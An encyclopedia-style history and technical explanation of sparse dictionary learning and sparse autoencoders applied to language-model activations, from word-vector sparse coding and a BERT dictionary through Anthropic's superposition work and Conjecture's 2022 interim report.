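# Sparse dictionary learning on language models before Anthropic's scaled sparse autoencoders

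## How a sparse autoencoder separates overlapping features

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that take a large collection of vectors and look for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. In 2022 and 2023, Conjecture (a small company), a loose group of independent researchers, and Anthropic (which develops the Claude models) applied these methods to the internal states of language models. All three used sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks that learn to reproduce the internal states of a larger network while using few of their own units at a time. Anthropic later trained sparse autoencoders on its production models. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's output by the computations inside it.

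### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Researchers usually read activations from the MLP layer or the residual stream. The MLP layer is a block of artificial neurons, and each number in its activation is the output of one neuron. The residual stream is a running sum that every block of the network reads from and adds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

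A feature is a direction in the space of activations that is meant to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script". How far the activation extends along the direction gives the strength of the property, and features that are present together simply add up:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a strength. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". There is less agreement about what should count as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They tentatively use the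 third.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. A neuron that responds to only one is monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one polysemantic neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

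Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, can have a harmless cause. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees away from its neurons, every neuron responds to both, and rotating the axes back separates the features completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this case to show that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that features overlap.

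A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Rotating the axes would not remove this overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks, but for large language models it began as a hypothesis.

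### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Place three directions of length one 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5, so all three overlap.

Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 2, so the activation is x = (2, 0). To read the features back, we take the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference. ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, removes them and leaves (2, 0, 0), the exact feature strengths. The same method works for any single active feature at any strength.

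ReLU matters here because no linear readout could have removed the interference. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one line. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is active, so at p = 0.01 it is about 99 percent.

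When the first two features in the plane are both active with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). The readout identifies the right two features but halves their strength, because each one's overlap with the other subtracts 0.5. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same activation, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

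Using weights other than d₁, d₂ and d₃ does not fix the readout for pairs of features. The first feature's weight vector must be perpendicular to d₂ to report that feature correctly when the second is also present, and perpendicular to d₃ to report it correctly when the third is. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

So the method depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If each of the three features is active independently on 1 percent of inputs, about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to 57 percent, and the readout is wrong more often than right.

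Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allows features to overlap less. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of m unit directions in n dimensions, √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). This limit is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. The overlap in trained networks may be well above the limit, but the limit is low enough that several features could be active together without obscuring each other.

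Older methods of finding structure in data fail on this example. Principal component analysis picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In a plane it has to stop after two directions, so it cannot return all three features. It also fails to return any two of them. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the data vary by the same amount in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is as good as any other. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, its first post on the subject, made the general point in December 2022 that the familiar techniques find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, while superposition involves more.

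### The autoencoder and its loss

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. A dictionary with 4,096 directions for 512 neurons is overcomplete by a factor of eight. This makes the problem hard because many different sets of strengths can produce the same activation. In the plane, for example, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both give (0.5, 0.866). Dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding, selects the set with the least activity, here (1, 1, 0).

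A solver that searches for the sparsest answer afresh for every input would therefore get the pair right where the dot products got it wrong. But the exact search is computationally intractable in general, and language models produce activations by the billion. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one cheap step that it learns in advance. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

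f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the dictionary directions. W has one row of weights for each direction, b shifts the point at which each hidden unit switches on, and c is a fixed offset that centres the data. The readout in the plane was an autoencoder of this kind, with both offsets at zero and the rows of W equal to the columns of D. In practice, the rows of W can differ from the columns of D. Bricken and colleagues found that where several dictionary directions nearly coincide, their encoder weights tilt away from one another, which reduces confusion between the directions.

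They also saw an advantage in using an encoder that takes little compute. A powerful solver might extract features that the language model itself could not, whereas an encoder built like one of the model's MLP layers should be able to extract about the same features as the model.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, store the activations from one layer, and adjust W, D and the offsets step by step to lower the loss:

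loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the hidden units' absolute activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Counting the active units would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

The columns of D must also keep a length of one. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

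### Shrinkage and dead features

The L1 penalty has a side effect that one number is enough to show. Suppose the autoencoder has a single feature, present in the activation with strength 2, and let λ be 1. If the autoencoder reports strength g, its loss is

(2 − g)² + |g|

The loss is lowest at g = 1.5, where it is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. At the correct answer, g = 2, the loss is 2. Training therefore makes the autoencoder's answer too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to Tibshirani, who described it in 1996 as a general property of L1 penalties.

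In this one-feature case, the best answer for any true strength s is s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. This subtraction makes the estimates of strong features too low and sets weak ones to zero. With λ at 1, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Weaker features also lose a larger share of their strength, so a strength of 10 loses 5 percent while a strength of 1 loses half.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how much the penalty lowers feature strengths in a small artificial model. Refitting the strengths without the penalty, while keeping the same features active, raised them by 22.5 percent. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, rescaling afterwards only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions that the autoencoder learns.

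Training can also leave part of the dictionary unused. A hidden unit is called a dead feature if its input to ReLU is negative for every activation in the data, so that it always outputs zero. No gradient reaches its weights, so it tends to stay that way. In Conjecture's experiments on artificial data, dead features appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Bricken and colleagues revived dead features during training by resetting their weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

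### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

A different dictionary can reconstruct points in the plane better than the true one. One example has four directions: right, left, up and down. For any point, the dot products followed by ReLU give its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the decoder rebuilds the point exactly. The error is zero for both single features and pairs, while the true directions, with the simple readout used above, get the pairs wrong. However, the data come from three features, none of which is "up".

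Only the L1 penalty favors the true directions over the four-way dictionary. Under the true directions, a single feature of strength 2 has an L1 penalty of 2. Under the four-way dictionary, the first feature also has a penalty of 2, because it lies along one of the four directions, but the second and third each have a penalty of 1 + 1.73 = 2.73. Preferring the true directions therefore assumes that the network's features are sparse and that λ is sensibly chosen.

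Conjecture's researchers tested their autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found a range of sparsity penalties in which the learned directions matched the true ones. They measured the match by mean max cosine similarity, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest learned direction. With penalties below that range, the autoencoders could reconstruct the data well but match the true features poorly, a failure the researchers had half expected.

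Bal measured the same trade-off in an artificial model that represented 22 features well in eight dimensions. From the weakest L1 penalty he tried to the strongest, the squared error more than quadrupled from 0.0031, while the share of those features with a close match in the dictionary rose from 15 to 77 percent. This is one researcher's preprint on a tiny model, but the direction of the result agrees with Conjecture's.

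Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) ran a larger artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of the four recent designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variance. The remaining 29 percent or so is too much to count as low error, so Bal's comparison bears more directly on whether low error is enough.

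Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare against. Squared error also weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much the model depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues' 2024 work in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 of its hidden units on a cluster around one highly variable direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token of the text barely changed the model's output.

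A common way to test a dictionary as a whole is to replace the original activation in the language model with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. With the four-way dictionary, the predictions would not change, because its reconstructions are exact.

The autoencoder is trained without any information about how the model uses its activations, so regularities in the text alone could produce features that look coherent. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested features one at a time by ablation. They subtracted a feature's contribution (its strength times its direction) from the activation, ran the rest of the model, and looked at which predictions changed. If removing an "Arabic script" feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, the feature is connected to the model's behaviour.

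Bal ablated every feature that a dictionary seemed to have recovered. In a well-trained autoencoder, ablation had no effect for 2 of 22 matches, because the matching hidden unit never activated when the feature was present. In a badly trained one, it had no effect for 17 of 22. This happens partly because the usual test of a match ignores sign. When two features point in opposite directions, a dictionary direction that belongs to one also counts as a near-perfect match for the other, but ReLU keeps its hidden unit at zero when only the other feature is present.

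## Academic sparse coding of word vectors and language models, to 2023

Academic researchers applied sparse dictionaries to language for years before anyone proposed them as a way to undo superposition. They took the method from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) cut photographs of natural scenes into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then searched for 192 patterns that could approximate any patch as a weighted sum of a few of them. Their algorithm repeatedly held the patterns fixed while finding sparse weights for a batch of patches, then held the weights fixed while adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

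The patterns became short edges, each with its own position, angle and width. Physiologists had already found that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to much the same stimuli, so favoring sparse descriptions had reproduced a known property of the brain. Olshausen and Field moved on to overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set* (1997).

Language researchers had no equivalent of the physiologists' recordings, so they could check a dictionary only by reading it themselves, asking other people to read it, or testing whether it helped with some task.

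### Word vectors

Methods such as GloVe and word2vec give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The individual numbers in such a vector mean little to a reader. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted four existing sets of word vectors into longer, sparser ones. They minimised squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, as a sparse autoencoder does, but used no encoder. Instead, the optimiser directly adjusted both the dictionary and the strength of each dictionary direction for each word. For the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, they used a dictionary of 3,000 directions, and 91 percent of the resulting strengths were zero.

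Faruqui and colleagues mainly wanted better inputs for other language software. Their new vectors raised the average score across the four sets of vectors and seven benchmark tasks from 71.0 to 75.2. Some of that gain may come from length, since a classifier given 3,000 numbers per word has more features to use than one given 300. For GloVe, performance peaked when the new vectors were ten times as long as the originals.

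They also ran a blind test of how readable the dimensions were. In each puzzle, a judge saw five words and had to pick out the intruder. Four of the words ranked at the top of one dimension, and the intruder ranked low on it. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Three judges worked through 100 puzzles for each set of vectors. They found the intruder 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20 percent. The improvement is moderate, and the puzzles covered only the 25 highest-variance dimensions in each set.

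Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, asked what a single vector does with a word that has several meanings. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

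v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Under their statistical model of text, each weight equals the share of the word's uses with the corresponding meaning. If "tie" meant clothing in 60 percent of its uses and a drawn match in the rest, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing both members of a pair of ordinary words with one invented word throughout the text, then trained a vector for each invented word. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted one averaged 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

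The equation alone cannot recover the meanings, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v(tie). Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share a small dictionary of directions. Sharing limits the possible answers, because a direction for clothing has to help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". They trained 300-dimensional vectors on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and ran k-SVD, a standard algorithm that alternates between choosing a few directions for each vector and improving the directions. They allowed each word at most five directions instead of using an L1 penalty. The best dictionary had about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse.

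For "tie", the words nearest the five atoms related to clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is an error, and Arora and colleagues noted that the algorithm often gets the last atom or two wrong. They also tested the method on 200 ambiguous words, giving it 20 senses for each word, some true and the rest taken from other words. When it picked four senses per word, 65 percent of its picks were right and it found 75 percent of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers.

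Arora and colleagues chose the dictionary's size by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points and checking whether the same atoms recurred. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. Later work on sparse autoencoders also relied on this kind of check, using mean max cosine similarity to compare two learned dictionaries. Arora and colleagues filtered out about 100 atoms that had no recognisable meaning.

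Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" in its vector. The mathematics is close to that of the later superposition hypothesis, but the cause of the mixing differs. A word's fixed vector mixes its meanings because the training method allows only one vector per word and has to average over all its uses. In the superposition hypothesis, the mixing comes from a shortage of dimensions. Arora and colleagues' explanation of word ambiguity gave no reason to expect the same structure inside a network that computes a new vector for every context.

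In 2018, Anant Subramanian, Danish Pruthi and colleagues introduced sparse autoencoders to this line of work with *SPINE*. They trained one with 1,000 hidden units on 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors. They replaced the L1 penalty with one that limited each unit's average activity across the vocabulary and another that pushed individual activations towards zero or one. In intruder tests like those of Faruqui and colleagues, human judges did considerably better with these vectors than with the earlier sparse ones. An overcomplete sparse autoencoder for language, with human evidence that its units were readable, therefore existed four years before Conjecture's report. There was no strong reason to use an autoencoder, however, because a vocabulary is a small, fixed set of vectors that a slower solver could process in full. The encoder's speed becomes important only with the far larger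 volume of a language model's activations.

Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Olshausen (2019) returned to a conventional solver in *Word embedding visualization via dictionary learning*. They presented the dictionary as a way to look inside word vectors, and showed that many of its directions had a clear grammatical or semantic meaning. Chen and Olshausen then applied the approach to a transformer, in a paper that illustrates the idea with the word "apple". Its vector splits into weighted parts for mobile technology and IT (0.22), fruit (0.16), organisms (0.11) and desserts (0.09), but the largest part (0.42) is labelled only "other".

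### A dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues published that paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, in 2021. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using a version with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Unlike GloVe, BERT computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so the vectors for "left" in "he left the house" and "his left hand" can be far apart.

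Researchers at the time mostly studied such models with probes, small classifiers trained to read a known property, such as part of speech, from the model's vectors. A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for, so Yun and colleagues wanted a method that could find patterns nobody had anticipated. This remains one of the main arguments for dictionary learning.

Yun et al. (2021) collected the residual stream at the output of each BERT layer and learned a single dictionary for all layers. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, they expected a direction that appears early to persist in later layers. They called the dictionary's directions transformer factors.

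They minimised the same loss as a sparse autoencoder, apart from a factor of one half on the squared error and the missing offset c, and they also allowed no negative strengths. But they found the strengths differently, by running an iterative solver called FISTA on each batch of 200 vectors. Each iteration moves the strengths to lower the squared error, subtracts a fixed amount from all of them, and sets any negative ones to zero. They ran 1,000 iterations per batch, although about 300 were usually enough, and then adjusted the dictionary by a single step, giving frequent tokens less weight so that words like "the" would not dominate. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27.

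Yun and colleagues averaged each factor's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer of BERT to see where the factor matters, and the plotted averages formed smooth curves. Factors that peaked in the early layers and faded slowly usually stood for one meaning of one word. Factors that peaked after layer 6 stood for patterns within phrases and sentences or across longer stretches of text. The researchers could not use the curves to tell these two kinds of pattern apart, so they sorted them by hand.

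### Testing the factors

Yun and colleagues tested factor 30 most carefully. At the input to BERT, it responded to "left" in every sense. By layer 4, all of its strongest examples used "left" as a verb meaning to depart. They then tried to distinguish this verb from other uses of "left" by the strength of factor 30 alone, using the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have marked each word's part of speech. This classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained further for part-of-speech tagging and 94.1 for an older tagger.

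Yun and colleagues concluded that the single factor outperformed both supervised systems. But it beat BERT by only 0.2 points, on one word that they chose because the factor already seemed to track it, and their classifier also needed labelled examples to set its threshold. Still, the test shows that an unsupervised method isolated a distinction that BERT makes, and that a single number was enough to detect it.

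For ten factors that tracked sentence patterns, they took the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and counted how many matched their description of the factor. One factor responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its examples matched at layers 4 and 6, where it responded to brackets and numbers more generally, but 64.5 percent matched at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. A factor for institutions followed by their abbreviations reached only 63 percent at layer 10.

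They also edited sentences to see how a factor's strength would change. Factor 35, which they described as detecting consecutive adjectives, had a strength of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The edits gave these results:

| Change to the sentence | Strength of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
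| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Adjectives hidden | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took the scores to confirm their description of the factor. But the sentence with three of its adjectives removed scored higher than the one with four neutral adjectives in a row. That is hard to explain if the factor detects consecutive adjectives, and easier if it responds to the language of reviews, where praise and complaint often come in lists. Experiments like this are useful partly because they can reveal that a label is wrong.

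Some factors responded to longer patterns. Factor 297 responded to repeated text, whatever the words were, and factor 322 to the opening of a biography. Yun and colleagues used LIME to find which words drove such a factor. LIME repeatedly hides random tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the factor's strength. For factor 322, the date of birth, names, family relations and career all contributed.

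Yun and colleagues based the labels on their own reading, and their paper has no blind test like the one Faruqui and colleagues used six years earlier. Some labels look too narrow. The strongest examples for the factor labelled "Male name" include two passages with Latin species names, one about a mushroom and one about a dinosaur. They acknowledged the danger of picking only good examples and built a website where readers could browse the factors.

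In all these experiments, they changed the text and observed how the factor responded. They did not remove or strengthen a factor inside BERT to see how the model's predictions changed, so the results don't show whether BERT uses the directions they found. They also did not measure how well BERT would work if the dictionary's reconstructions replaced its activations.

### Whether the dictionary was overcomplete

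Bricken and colleagues described Yun and colleagues' dictionary as undercomplete, meaning that it has fewer directions than the space has dimensions. Yun and colleagues gave no size for the dictionary they trained on BERT. They wrote that a dictionary "typically" has more directions than dimensions, but they were describing the general method. The factors they released for browsing are numbered from 0 to 531. If those are all of them, the dictionary has 532 directions for 768 dimensions, or about 0.7 per dimension, and Bricken and colleagues' description is right. The dictionaries for word vectors had between three and twenty directions per dimension.

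The dictionary was too small to test for superposition, that is, whether BERT stores more features than it has dimensions. It had 532 factors, and a space of 768 dimensions has room for all of them at right angles, so BERT could contain them without any overlap. If BERT does store more features than dimensions, a dictionary of this size has to leave most of them out or merge them, and this one also had to cover several layers at once. Sparse coding was still useful because, unlike principal component analysis, it looked for directions that are rarely active.

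The amount of data was also small by later standards. Yun and colleagues trained on 40 million vectors, in 200,000 steps of 200 vectors each, which took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, 200 times as many, for a much smaller language model. They had tried several conventional solvers first, and chose an autoencoder partly because it could handle that volume.

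### Other routes to sparse features in 2022 and 2023

Few people followed up the BERT experiment, but other researchers looked for ways to make networks sparse and readable during training. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that requiring neurons' activity to be nonnegative, and penalizing both activity and connection weights, encourages each neuron to represent a single factor of variation. A sparse autoencoder's hidden units are under similar constraints, since ReLU rules out negative values and the L1 penalty penalizes activity. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect readable units from a sparse autoencoder, although it concerns networks with enough neurons to give each factor its own.

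In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Rylan Schaeffer, Olshausen and Gabriel Kreiman obtained sparsity by adding random noise to a network's inputs during training. They showed that the noise acts like three extra terms in the loss, which together make neurons fire rarely and specialise. The neurons of a network trained to reconstruct noisy images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, came to resemble cells in the visual cortex, as Olshausen and Field's patterns had in 1996. Bricken was later first author of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

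Both papers concern how a network develops during training, so neither provides a way to decompose an already trained language model. Training for sparsity may not suit language models anyway. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried it, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things, because a language model can predict better when one neuron represents several features imprecisely than when it represents one feature exactly and ignores the rest.

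In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on existing language models to detect a given property from a small number of neurons, k, and varied k. If one neuron is enough, the model has a dedicated neuron for the property, and if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the property is spread across several neurons. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many properties depended on combinations of polysemantic neurons, as superposition predicts, while the middle layers had some dedicated neurons, including one for French text. These results gave the superposition hypothesis some of its first support in real language models. But the method was supervised, so it could test for a feature only after someone had named it and collected examples.

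Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman combined a learned dictionary with causal tests in *Codebook Features*, which appeared in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper. They gave each transformer layer a bottleneck that replaced the activation with the sum of a few vectors from a large learned list, the codebook, and then trained the whole model further to work with these replacements. In a small network modelling a system with far more states than the network had neurons, separate codes came to represent separate states, and switching on a code made the network behave as if it were in that state. In language models of up to 410 million parameters, switching on the code for a topic steered the text towards it. The method modestly reduced performance. More importantly for interpretability, it changed the model, so the codes describe the retrained network, and the original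 may have worked differently.

### Uptake of the BERT result

By 2021, academic researchers had published overcomplete dictionaries, a sparse autoencoder, blind tests of readability and an application to a transformer, but no project had combined all four. Olshausen came closest to connecting this research, having taken part in the work on images, word vectors, BERT and noise. Yun and colleagues presented their paper at an online workshop in June 2021 and released their code. The survey by Bricken and colleagues includes no other application of dictionary learning to a transformer before *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022.

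Small signs suggest that interpretability researchers knew of it. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a blogger, credwood, called it the most promising work in the area. The post is undated, but credwood wrote that Anthropic had published results only on toy models, which places the post before October 2023. credwood adapted the code to models like GPT and proposed learning separate dictionaries for the residual stream before and after each MLP layer, but lacked the computing power to train one and hoped that Anthropic would.

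## Late 2022: the superposition paper and Conjecture's interim report

In September 2022, fifteen months after Yun and colleagues presented their BERT dictionary, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They worked out when a network gains by overlapping its features, which gave researchers a reason to look for more features than a network has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

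Their main experiment used a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature. The same matrix reads the features back, so the readout consists of dot products followed by ReLU, as in the example of three features in a plane. Training lowers the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by a constant I that sets its importance:

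loss = I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …

Elhage and colleagues had the network represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

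In the pentagon, neighbouring directions of length one have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones have a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readout before ReLU is therefore 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative numbers. A negative offset b can remove the two values of 0.31 as well, but it also lowers the active feature's readout below 1. Errors are worse when several features are active together, but this becomes rare as sparsity increases. With five independent features, two or more are active on 26 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity, and on 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity. At high enough sparsity, the occasional large errors add less to the average error than ignoring a feature altogether would.

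Without ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. In larger versions with ReLU, the features settled into regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra.

Elhage and colleagues could read the directions straight from W because they had decided what the features were. Nobody can do this for a language model, and they listed three strategies for dealing with superposition there:

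- train models that have no superposition, for example by penalising hidden activity, and accept worse performance for a given size;
- leave the model alone and find an overcomplete set of directions afterwards;
- change the model just enough to make its directions easier to find afterwards.

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that finding features after training would be a large engineering problem, because a big model might need an enormous dictionary and nobody would know how many features to look for.

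### Artificial activations with known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at Conjecture, tried searching for features after training. They published their first results in December 2022 as *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Before applying an autoencoder to a language model, they tested whether it could recover known directions from artificial activations, which they built from features they had created.

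They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value. The features therefore overlapped, but each pair overlapped far less than any two of the three directions in the plane, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in absolute value.

Sharkey and colleagues then gave each feature a probability of being active. They drew correlated numbers from a normal distribution, one per feature, and converted each to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. They reduced these values exponentially along the list of features, so that some features would be more common than others, and rescaled them so that 5 of the 512 features would be active at once on average. For each feature, they then made a separate random draw to determine whether it was active. They gave each active feature a random strength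 between 0 and 1, multiplied its direction by that strength, and summed the results to get the artificial activation.

This procedure only partly imitates a network in which some features tend to appear together. A commenter on the report pointed out that it correlates the features' probabilities of being active but, given those probabilities, activates each feature independently. One of the researchers agreed.

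Other commenters questioned the use of random directions and the choice to give every feature the same range of strengths. One suggested training a network like that of Elhage and colleagues and using the directions it learned. The researchers replied that such a network spreads its features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart without any training. They had no principled defence for the range of strengths. They also accepted that two features per dimension might be too few, because real networks probably have much stronger interference.

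### The autoencoder and the measure of recovery

The autoencoder had the form described earlier, but without the offset that centres the data. In most of the artificial experiments it had 512 hidden units, the same as the number of true features. Its loss was

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²/n + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)/J

Here n is the number of dimensions, J is the number of hidden units, and α is the L1 coefficient that the researcher chooses. Dividing the penalty by J later turned out to be a mistake.

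To measure success, Sharkey and colleagues used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the G true features, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the learned directions. Then

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, t_g)

This is the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest learned direction, so a perfect dictionary scores 1. Taking the maximum is necessary because the autoencoder may learn the features in any order. It also allows the two dictionaries to differ in size.

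MMCS depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the dictionary of right, left, up and down matches the three true features with similarities of 1, 0.87 and 0.87, so it scores 0.91 despite getting two of the three wrong. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions would score only about 0.19 against 512 true features. A score close to 1 in the artificial experiments is therefore hard to get by chance.

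MMCS also doesn't penalize duplicate or meaningless directions in a dictionary, because it counts only the learned direction that best matches each true feature. And an average of 0.6 could mean that the dictionary recovered every feature roughly, or that it recovered some exactly and missed the rest. Commenters therefore asked to see the individual similarities, and the researchers agreed that this would help.

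### What the autoencoder recovered

MMCS was high for α between about 0.03 and 0.3 when the dictionary was its true size. This range corresponds to λ between 0.015 and 0.15 in the notation used earlier, where λ multiplies the sum of activations and the squared error is not averaged. In the one-feature case, the penalty lowers each strength by λ/2, which is between 0.0075 and 0.075. The strengths in the artificial data averaged 0.5, so even the largest penalty in this range would have erased only the weakest features.

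The tenfold range meant that the setting did not have to be exact. Dictionary size mattered even less. Sharkey and colleagues recovered almost all of the true features with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. A researcher who did not know how many features to expect could therefore choose a large dictionary.

Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger values of α, so the two settings had to be searched together. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, found this strange because adding useless directions to a dictionary should not change how strong the penalty can be before the useful ones disappear. He asked whether the loss was being divided by the number of dimensions somewhere.

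The penalty on each unit was in effect α/J, where J was the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty unless α doubled too. The researchers had left the averaging out of their description of the loss, and corrected the description after Steiner's question. At the time, they defended the division as a way to keep the penalty from changing with dictionary size. In a later retrospective, Sharkey called it "pretty silly". If the data contain a fixed number of features, a larger dictionary should not have a weaker penalty on each unit. He wrote that the division had made good settings unnecessarily hard to find, and credited Logan Smith, who worked on a later project that Sharkey supervised, with identifying the problem.

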